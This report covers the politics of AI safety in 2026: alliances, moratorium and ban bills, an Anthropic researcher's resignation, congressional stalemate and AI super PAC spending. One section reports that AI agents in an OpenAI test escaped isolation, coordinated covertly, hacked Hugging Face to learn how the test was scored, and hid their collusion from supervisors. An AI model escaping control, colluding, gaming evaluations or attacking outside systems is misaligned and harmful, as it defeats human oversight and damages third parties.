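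Much of this dispute is over a factual question, how likely AI is to escape human control. Someone who puts the chance near zero will see any money spent on preventing it as wasted. The two sides also differ in their values, since one gives priority to people who are already badly off, while the other tends to count everyone equally, including future generations. Yet Bristow and colleagues found a lot of agreement on policy. Both sides distrust AI companies, blame competitive pressure, and want binding rules and assessments of a system's effects.

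By 2026 some campaigners had started to act on that agreement. In February PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put attendance at about 300, compared with a few dozen at PauseAI's protest the previous summer. The marchers included illustrators angry about AI companies using their work, people worried about data centres' water use, and a few who feared extinction. They agreed on "slow down", an easy slogan to chant that doesn't specify what to slow or for how long.

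### Allies on the left and right

The attempt to recruit from both American parties began in earnest in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Glenn Beck, the conservative broadcaster; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Other signatories included retired military leaders, clergy and Prince Harry. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, though all three had signed the vaguer extinction statement in 2023.

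The institute then broadened the message. In March 2026 unions, faith organisations, conservative media figures and progressive campaigns issued shared principles for "pro-human" AI, according to the announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). On 15 September Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders appeared at a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (Javaid, 2026) described its purpose as convincing Congress to move faster on curbing AI's effects. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, joined them, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). The next day the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), though the timing alone doesn't show that the assembly persuaded her.

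Support from both parties gives restrictions some protection against a change of president and makes it harder for opponents to describe them as a left-wing cause. But each new ally can alienate an existing one. World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) attacked Sanders and two union leaders for sharing a platform with Bannon and with an organiser of the rally before the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and called this an alliance with "the fascist right". That outlet is far to the left of nearly everyone in Congress, but plenty of more moderate people who work on bias and civil rights would probably be uncomfortable on that platform too.

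### The data centre moratorium

Sanders had already tried to put all these concerns into one bill. The 24 March draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with warnings from ten prominent people. Six of them talk about AI replacing workers, and only Hinton estimates the chance of extinction, at 10 to 20 percent. A second list quotes calls for regulation or a pause, including the 2023 pause letter and the October 2025 statement.

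The bill would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre. It covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as sites that draw more than 20 megawatts (roughly what 16,000 American homes use) and have the dense or liquid-cooled equipment typical of AI. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it.

| Part of the bill | Concerns behind it | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
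|---|---|---|
| No new or upgraded AI data centres | Power bills, local harm, the speed of AI | Slows growth in computing, but existing sites keep running |
| Federal approval of AI products before release | Safety, privacy, jobs, "the future of humanity" | Possibly large, but misses dangers that arise before release |
| Protection against job losses, and shared wealth | Inequality | Little |
| Local consent, union jobs, no subsidies, no rise in bills or environmental harm | Communities and workers | Little, apart from further delay |
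| No chip exports for AI to countries without comparable laws | Competition from abroad | Slows countries that depend on American chips |

Halting data centre construction would reduce the risk of catastrophe somewhat, because training and running the most capable models takes enormous amounts of computing. But developers could keep using the data centres they already have. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given result each year, the same chips could do eight times as much after three years. Developers would also have to choose between serving customers and training new models, and they might well cut back on serving customers first.

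Federal approval is the condition that people who fear catastrophe should care about most, since it amounts to licensing. But it applies to products before their release, and the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so a rule about releases wouldn't necessarily have stopped them. The bill would also require the energy secretary to publish eleven kinds of information about each data centre, including water use, noise, wages and cooling chemicals, but none about what the AI models trained there can do.

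Supporters could answer that the moratorium is mainly a bargaining tool, since it would give companies that badly want to build a reason to accept licensing. This is a reasonable hope, but the conditions for ending the moratorium don't bind a later Congress, which could lift it with an ordinary law that met only some of them.

Suppose 60 senators voted for the moratorium, 45 because of power bills and jobs and 15 because they feared catastrophe. The companies then offer to pay for their own power plants and hire union labour. If that satisfies the 45, they can join the 40 original opponents and lift the moratorium without requiring licensing. Power plants are expensive, but for the companies they may be a much smaller concession than letting an agency block their products. People who fear catastrophe would have gained little from the alliance beyond a delay, though some of them value delay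 for its own sake.

On the other hand, they could never have got 60 votes alone. Local opposition to data centres is much larger than any movement about extinction. In a Gallup poll in May 2026, about seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre near their community. The alliance makes most sense for those who think any delay is useful. It makes less sense for those who want a particular safeguard, unless they can get it written into the first law rather than into a list of conditions. People who think the risk is negligible would see mostly drawbacks: less investment, more expensive computing, and slower progress on useful applications of AI.

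### Arguments that campaigners don't believe

An alliance like this tempts people to campaign on harms they privately think are minor. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's Brain research team, criticises organisations that survey people to find whatever will turn them against AI. He respects those who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to the switch to messages about warfare, the environment, jobs and children after a large British study found that warnings about extinction didn't work. He thinks data centres already do much less environmental harm than the public believes, and that exaggerated fears lead to bad laws. His example is the fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies encouraged and which he blames for millions of deaths from air pollution.

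The Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations, is open about testing its messages. It advertises campaigns based on "messaging proven to move people from concern to action".

One reply to Ng is that companies test their messages too, and that choosing which of several true concerns to mention first is ordinary politics. A parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about extinction may both sincerely want independent testing. Fear was also not the main cause of American reactor delays, which weakens Ng's example. A data centre can raise its neighbours' power bills even if it is very efficient for the work it does.

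But this reply doesn't cover a campaigner who fights a data centre over its water use and would still fight it if it used no water. Neighbours who joined because of the water would have good reason to feel used, and a journalist who found out would have a damaging story. For a group whose main asset is expert credibility, the extra support doesn't seem worth that risk. Campaigners can mostly avoid the problem by saying openly what else worries them, and the Engagious tests suggest this needn't put people off, at least when the script begins with present problems and includes a real incident.

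### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

A wider movement also attracts people its founders can't control. *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, by Leicht, warns the field against "summoning spirits" largely for this reason. In 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint — AI doomsday projections*. OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming them, but the accusation can still damage the reputation of peaceful groups.

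The experiments on radical groups come from other movements. In 2022 the sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 people about animal rights and climate campaigns. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical group in the same movement, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical tactics, such as property destruction, produced this effect, but radical demands alone didn't. If that holds for AI, a group that calls politely for a permanent ban won't make mandatory testing look moderate, although campaigners often assume it will.

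Real protests fit this pattern to some extent. A survey questioned about 1,400 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a British motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of the group also became somewhat more supportive of Friends of the Earth, though this is only a correlation. In six earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests reduced support for the movements that used them. Radical groups therefore seem to reduce their own support while sometimes increasing support for more moderate groups.

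The moderate group benefits only if people can tell it apart from the radicals. Friends of the Earth had been famous for fifty years, whereas few voters could distinguish PauseAI from Stop AI or from a policy institute in Washington. None of the experiments involved an attack on someone's home, and it would be foolish to expect the moderate group to benefit from the contrast with radicals after one.

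### Stop everyone, or keep careful companies ahead?

Even leaving aside their allies and radicals, people who fear catastrophic AI disagree about what they want. Some, like PauseAI, want frontier development to stop. Others think powerful AI is coming anyway and that the world is safer if careful developers lead. Anthropic has used this argument to justify its existence. Critics answer that each careful company adds a competitor to the race, and that its researchers would do more good by refusing to take part.

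The disagreement depends on how much backing a careful company would reduce the danger from AI and how much it would lower the chance of a halt. To take made-up numbers, if an all-out push for a halt has a 30% chance of success, a halt removes the danger, and the chance of catastrophe is otherwise 20%, the overall risk is 14%. If backing a careful company lowers the chance of a halt to 10% but halves the danger if development continues, the overall risk falls to 9%. If the company only reduces the danger from 20% to 16%, the overall risk is 14.4%, and pushing for a halt is slightly better. Nobody knows the real numbers, and people on each side tend to be confident about different ones.

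The two camps have moved closer on slowing AI development. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). Sanders's bill quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as willing to support a pause or a slowdown if others also slowed. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about what to do while others haven't agreed to slow down. The data centre moratorium raises that question because it would bind every developer in the United States, including Anthropic, at once while leaving China free to build with its own chips.

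## What did the warnings of September 2026 change in Congress?

In July 2026, many of the AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke out and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the independent evaluator in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents also tried to hide their coordination and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

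The attack was a small case of people losing control of AI systems, far short of a catastrophe. Because it had already happened, legislators could cite it without asking anyone to trust a forecast.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

In an August letter (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), Sanders asked the AI companies to pause and reminded them of their own promises. He pointed out, for example, that Meta had said in 2025 that it would stop developing a model if it couldn't reduce a critical risk. On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), they cited the July attack and complained that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover it.

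The bill would:

- permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models
- have that agency, which would have cabinet rank, monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
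- commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

The monitoring would cover models during tests, unlike the approvals in Sanders's data centre bill.

The definition of superintelligence is a bigger problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is much looser than the usual meaning, because it includes AI that only matches people, and on fewer tasks. The leading models of late 2026 arguably meet it, so a court could read the ban as covering products that companies already sell. The announcement describes the banned systems differently, as ones that "surpass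 human intelligence".

The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president, who would choose the head of the new agency. A president who disliked the pause could end it quickly with weak rules, and one who liked it could take years to write strict ones.

Sanders and Casar described the bill as "forthcoming" on 3 September, and a week later Sanders was still promising to introduce it soon. It is unclear whether they had formally introduced it by early December. Common Dreams reported that on the day of their announcement, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the much milder Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal standards agency would publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely.

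### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two people who led safety teams at Anthropic backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks said employees in more senior roles were generally more worried.

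Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but far fewer people noticed. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly a million in two days, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against data centres between February and September, so the warning reached people who were already annoyed with the industry. By September, 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about rising electricity rates. He also considers an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Because a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one,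 the 100 million views are no evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right than Sharma.

### Why people believed an insider

Critics have long said that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to raise their valuations and to invite rules that only the biggest firms can afford. It was hard to dismiss Coxon on those grounds. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He therefore lost money by resigning and gained nothing if Anthropic's valuation rose. Fortune (2026) made the same point, but criticised the post as less useful than it could have been because its main request was to other AI researchers.

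The sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right. He still had some financial interest because he owned shares in OpenAI, though strict regulation would presumably have hurt those shares. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried about what competition would do later.

The support from Hubinger and Marks should also carry somewhat less weight. People who lead safety teams often took the job because they were worried, so their agreement doesn't show what engineers in general think. But Hubinger and Marks had seen models that the public hadn't, and they departed from the reassuring tone that companies usually prefer.

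Industry leaders' apparent willingness to act against their own interests is a sign of honesty to people who already trust the warnings, but it suggests a hidden motive to people who don't. President Trump found it suspicious. He asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the danger a hoax.

### How members of Congress reacted

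Within about two days of the warnings, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had called the risk "scary as hell". Dozens of members, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, demanded urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, proposed a bipartisan select committee.

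This was a big change from the spring, when few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a top issue for voters. But most of Congress's 535 voting members evidently did not join in, and the leaders who decide what comes to a vote showed little urgency.

Some members thought the warning discredited the person giving it. The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon "I think he's wrong", and that people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually damage their own credibility. Yet this member supported a select committee because it would save other members' staff from having to learn about AI. People who reject a prediction can still support a proposal to study the problem, which probably explains why select committees were among the more popular ideas that week.

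### The competing bills

The attention mostly went to bills that legislators had written earlier. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced theirs on 29 September 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were building on a bill from the previous Congress. It helps to have a finished text in a policy window, but the Thune–Klobuchar draft, which Cruz was also working on, looked the most likely to pass and was still unpublished.

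The bills differed in what they required and who would enforce them. The last column covers how far each would help with an attack like the one in July, which happened during a test.

| Bill | Main requirement | Who could enforce it | Likely effect on an attack during a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | A new cabinet-level agency | Potentially large, because monitoring starts before release |
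| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz (draft) | Reasonable precautions against harm | The commerce secretary | Depends on whether "reasonable" includes secure testing |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Government testing, including for loss of control | The Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day | Could reveal the danger in advance, though the test itself needs secure containment |
| Lieu and Moran | A "kill switch" in the most powerful models | The Department of Homeland Security, which could order shutdowns | Limits the damage once somebody notices |
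| Kennedy | A kill switch that companies control | Each company decides when to use it | The same, if the company chooses to act |
| Gottheimer and Lawler | Voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents | Nobody | Little |

The Senate draft centred on a "duty of care". The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government could also block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and that the law would override state AI laws. The power to block a release would be a limited form of licensing, which shows how far some Republicans were willing to go in private talks.

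Kill switches were popular because they are easy to understand and few people want an AI system that nobody can turn off. But a switch does nothing until someone decides to use it, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done. The bills also differed on who should control the switch. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would have let the government order a shutdown. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, wanted to leave the decision with the companies.

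The other prominent bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, combined public safety plans with a three-year override of some state laws.

### Too little time and two powerful opponents

After Coxon's post, the House had only four working days left before the November elections. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. Johnson instead planned a vote that week on a narrow data centre bill. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that by late September, despite the alarm about extinction, the only measure Congress seemed likely to pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

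The short calendar is only part of the explanation, because Congress can move fast when its leaders want to. Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that the companies "can self-regulate". Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Their opposition mattered more than most members' because Johnson controlled which bills reached the House floor and Trump could veto any that passed. The lobbying research from around 2000 found that policy rarely changes when the president defends it, and the events of September 2026 fit that finding.

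Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to regulate itself first and Congress to write some of the results into law later. Several senators said their party's policy lunch on 15 September had not discussed AI regulation in depth. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, saw no bill close to a vote.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill faced another obstacle in the Commerce Committee, where it had sat since its introduction. Cruz, the committee's chair, was negotiating a different bill, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists only one of the committee's 28 members as a cosponsor. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to the leaders of Congress to ask for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol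 Hill*. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that on 15 September there was no timetable for a vote on their bill, Kennedy's or Sanders's.

### The argument about China

Johnson mainly objected that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. This is a serious argument against a pause that only one country observes. It is weaker against the other bills, because none of them included a moratorium.

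Suppose, to use invented numbers, that American companies are eight months ahead. If they stop for six months while Chinese companies carry on, their lead shrinks to two months. If the government instead holds each new model for a two-month review, the companies can train the next model during the review, so the lead falls once, to about six months, and stays there. Testing also takes staff and computing, but it doesn't shrink the lead every month as a pause does.

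The actual size of the American lead matters too. Trump said in late September that the United States was "leading by a lot", which, if true, means the country could delay somewhat without falling behind. People who fear catastrophe would add that a lead does little good if nobody can control the technology. Their opponents would answer that an uncontrollable Chinese system would be just as bad, and that American restraint does nothing to stop it. Sanders and Casar proposed to address this through international agreements, but their pause would begin whether or not China had agreed to anything.

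### State laws as the price of a federal one

The other big disagreement was about whether federal law should preempt state laws. The case for preemption is that one national standard is easier to follow than fifty, and could also bind companies in states that have passed no law. Republicans did not have the 60 Senate votes to pass preemption on their own, so they had to offer Democrats something in exchange. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations. She wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

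People who fear catastrophe had another reason to be cautious about the deal, because the duty of care was less reliable than the override. Once in effect, the override would apply no matter who was president, but the duty of care would depend on a commerce secretary choosing to ask for proof, and that secretary would serve a president who had called the danger a hoax. A bill could avoid much of this problem by making the safety duties automatic, or by delaying the override until the government was enforcing them. Without such a provision, refusing the deal was reasonable even for someone who badly wanted a federal law.

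### From momentum to a standstill

The most promising talks lost momentum within days. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the Klobuchar draft the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described renewed disputes over how far the bill should go. By 15 September, Thune was unsure that the bill would get "any traction".

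On 16 September, Kennedy planned to ask the Senate to pass his kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that saves weeks but lets any single senator stop a bill by objecting. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, quoted him as saying that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably in the session after them.

On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's post, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar agreed the committee would not act before the elections. Cruz said he was frustrated and that the two parties had not yet agreed on a text.

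### The voluntary accord

Later that day Trump had lunch at the White House with the leaders of most of the big AI companies and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord, which would include internal and external reviews of the technology. The White House did not immediately release the details. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and promised never to stifle AI's growth (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026). Johnson, who attended, promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

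External reviews could be useful if the reviewers are independent and can publish what they find. But a company faces no legal penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, and it is most likely to break one when keeping it becomes expensive. The testing agreements that followed the Bletchley summit had the same weakness.

The timing gives only limited support to the idea that the companies signed the accord to avoid a law, because the Senate talks had already stalled. But Johnson had announced the meeting two weeks earlier, and the expectation of some agreement may have made it easier for Republicans to wait.

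The executives at the lunch also disagreed with each other. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Dario Amodei had been calling for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced models before release. In September he asked the leading companies to slow down, and Musk and Altman wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger of runaway AI and emphasised each company's responsibility for its own products. One House Democrat had said that everyone, "including the industry", wanted regulation, but Johnson could truthfully reply that some of the industry's most powerful people did not.

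### What had changed by December

Congress had still not turned any of the September bills into law by early December. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches that were still waiting in committee. Judged by separate measures, the warnings had very uneven results:

| Measure | Before Coxon's post | By early December |
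|---|---|---|
| Attention | A few committed legislators | Dozens of members had called for action, and some were forming a caucus on AI safety |
| Bills | Several, mostly waiting in committee | More proposals, and new interest in the old ones |
| Company positions | Amodei wanted mandatory vetting, and Altman wanted more time for safety | Amodei wanted a slower pace under strong regulation, while Huang and Zuckerberg had played down the danger |
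| Votes | No law on frontier AI safety close to passing | No committee vote on the main Senate draft before the elections |
| Binding rules from Congress | None for frontier safety | None from the September bills |

The changes in the table weren't all due to Coxon. The July attack, the companies' own reports of agents escaping control, and anger about data centres added pressure for the same changes, and Altman had said several days before the resignation that safety needed more time. Coxon's post probably had its largest effect on attention, since Congress reacted within two days and members cited the warning by name. His effect on the companies' positions is much harder to separate from the effects of these other causes.

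The new caucus may matter more than the September speeches. Moran founded it with two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, to build bipartisan support for targeted safeguards. Whitesides called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a false one, which suggests that the caucus will favour testing over a ban. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator, wants a joint committee modelled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. A permanent committee would give legislators staff who understand the subject and a place to keep working on a bill after public attention moves on, but it would also give opponents another place to block the bill.

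Sanders was still calling for a pause and a ban. Amodei said he would accept a verifiable global pause that included China, but thought this unlikely. He preferred to slow development in democracies under strong regulation and to hold China back with limits on chip exports and better security at the labs. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, objected that technology executives were writing the rules for their own industry and funding the politicians who would vote on them. He doubted that Congress would ever "bite the hand that feeds it".

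Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January. That would remove Johnson's power to keep a bill off the House floor and let Democrats choose the committee chairs. But Trump would still be president, and without his support a restriction would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to become law.

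## What did campaign money and the 2026 elections show?

The elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, were the first general-election test of the AI industry's political spending. Most of it went through super PACs, which have no spending limit.

Campaign money can help decide who sits in Congress, and it can also influence politicians who aren't in the race. If a super PAC spends $8 million to defeat a candidate who wrote an AI bill, all 535 voting members of Congress learn that a similar bill might draw the same spending against them. That is about $15,000 per member. When a politician survives such an attack, colleagues learn that the position is safe to hold. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, says in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that the spending is partly about "sending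 a signal to other politicians". Too few people vote solely on the fear of catastrophic AI to decide many races, so these indirect effects probably matter more to people with that fear than who wins.

### Who paid, and for what

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its main donors as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who together gave another $25 million.

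Public First started a few months later to oppose it, and wants binding rules for frontier developers. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million, and that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that covers a network's other costs frees other donors' money for campaigns.

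Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, get their money from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. They care mostly about who controls AI, and they attack candidates to make the industry's money a liability. Reports often count them with Public First as "pro-safety". By that count, the pro-safety side outspent the industry's side in these elections, $44.4 million to $27.9 million, although much of the pro-safety money came from people at an AI company.

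It is unclear whether Public First mainly serves Anthropic. Leading the Future's supporters say that regulation protects established companies from new competitors, and Rogelberg thinks that a patchwork of state rules suits Anthropic. But OpenAI could afford to comply just as easily, and its president is one of the biggest donors to Leading the Future, so protection from small competitors can't fully explain Anthropic's funding of Public First. Rules modelled on what Anthropic already does could still cost OpenAI more. Even if Anthropic is sincere, the funding is a problem for people worried about AI, because a movement that relies on one developer for much of its political money will find it hard to campaign for anything that developer opposes.

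### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, had sponsored the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety, and wanted to do similar work in Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him.

Estimates of the AI money spent on his behalf range from $13 million to $19 million, mostly because reporters counted different groups. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives $13 million for Public First alone. City & State (2026) gives around $18 million, which includes a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. Rogelberg's $19 million covers pro-safety super PACs in general. All outside groups spent more than $39 million in total, according to Gothamist's *Micah Lasher wins primary for high profile Manhattan congressional seat*.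 That includes $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg in support of Micah Lasher, another assemblyman.

Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

Leading the Future gained very little from Bores' defeat, because the seat went to Lasher, who has much the same views on AI. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. Public First also failed, since it had wanted to claim credit for electing a champion of regulation.

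The effect on other politicians is harder to judge. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But his supporters spent more than twice as much as his attackers, which could explain the rise just as well. Lasher had Bloomberg's money and the retiring congressman's support, and observers expected him to win anyway.

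A Manhattan primary is also an easy place to support regulation. Utah provides better evidence that the position is politically safe. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator there, refused White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, then campaigned against the AI super PACs' money and won his race for the state Senate. Still, members of Congress can't learn much about their own risk from one state race.

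### The results in November

After the primaries, Leading the Future became cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Candidates it backed also lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina.

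Here are the results for the candidates whom Gage names, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats:

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Among these 13 candidates, every Democrat won and every Republican lost except Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska senator whom Public First had supported in his primary. Because party alone would have predicted 12 of the 13 outcomes, the results provide almost no evidence about whether voters preferred one network's position on AI to the other's.

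Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had 11 targets between them, and all of them lost. The 11 were ten people, because both groups opposed Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. The other was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles, and a swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat. His defeat is the most interesting result, but something local could easily have decided a single race.

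Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though four of the five Republicans it backed also lost. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

### Why the totals and win rates mislead

Published totals for campaign money in the 2026 elections range from about $50 million to $250 million. The highest, from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), covers political spending by both the crypto and AI industries.

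| Total | Reported by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | White | Crypto and AI super PACs together, in primaries and the general election |
| $79 million | Stan, from White's tracker | AI super PACs only, across 68 House and Senate seats |
| $72.3 million | Gage, from Transformer's tracker | AI-focused super PACs, as of 6 November |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First only, in primaries |

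The figures are fairly consistent. Crypto groups spent about $170 million, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI. The remaining difference between $79 million and $72.3 million is probably due to borderline groups such as Larsen's, which has a crypto donor but campaigns mainly on AI.

None of these totals covers all of Leading the Future's spending. The network raised over $100 million and had just over $20 million left, but the trackers attribute far less spending to it than the difference. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge found that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

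Two other findings seem to contradict each other but can both be right, because they count different spending. White's *Election results* reports that $92.4 million of $112 million in general-election spending went to competitive races. Sledge reports that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. White's figure includes $64 million that crypto groups spent on Ohio's Senate race alone. Sledge leaves out crypto and calculates the percentage from spending over the whole cycle, including the primaries.

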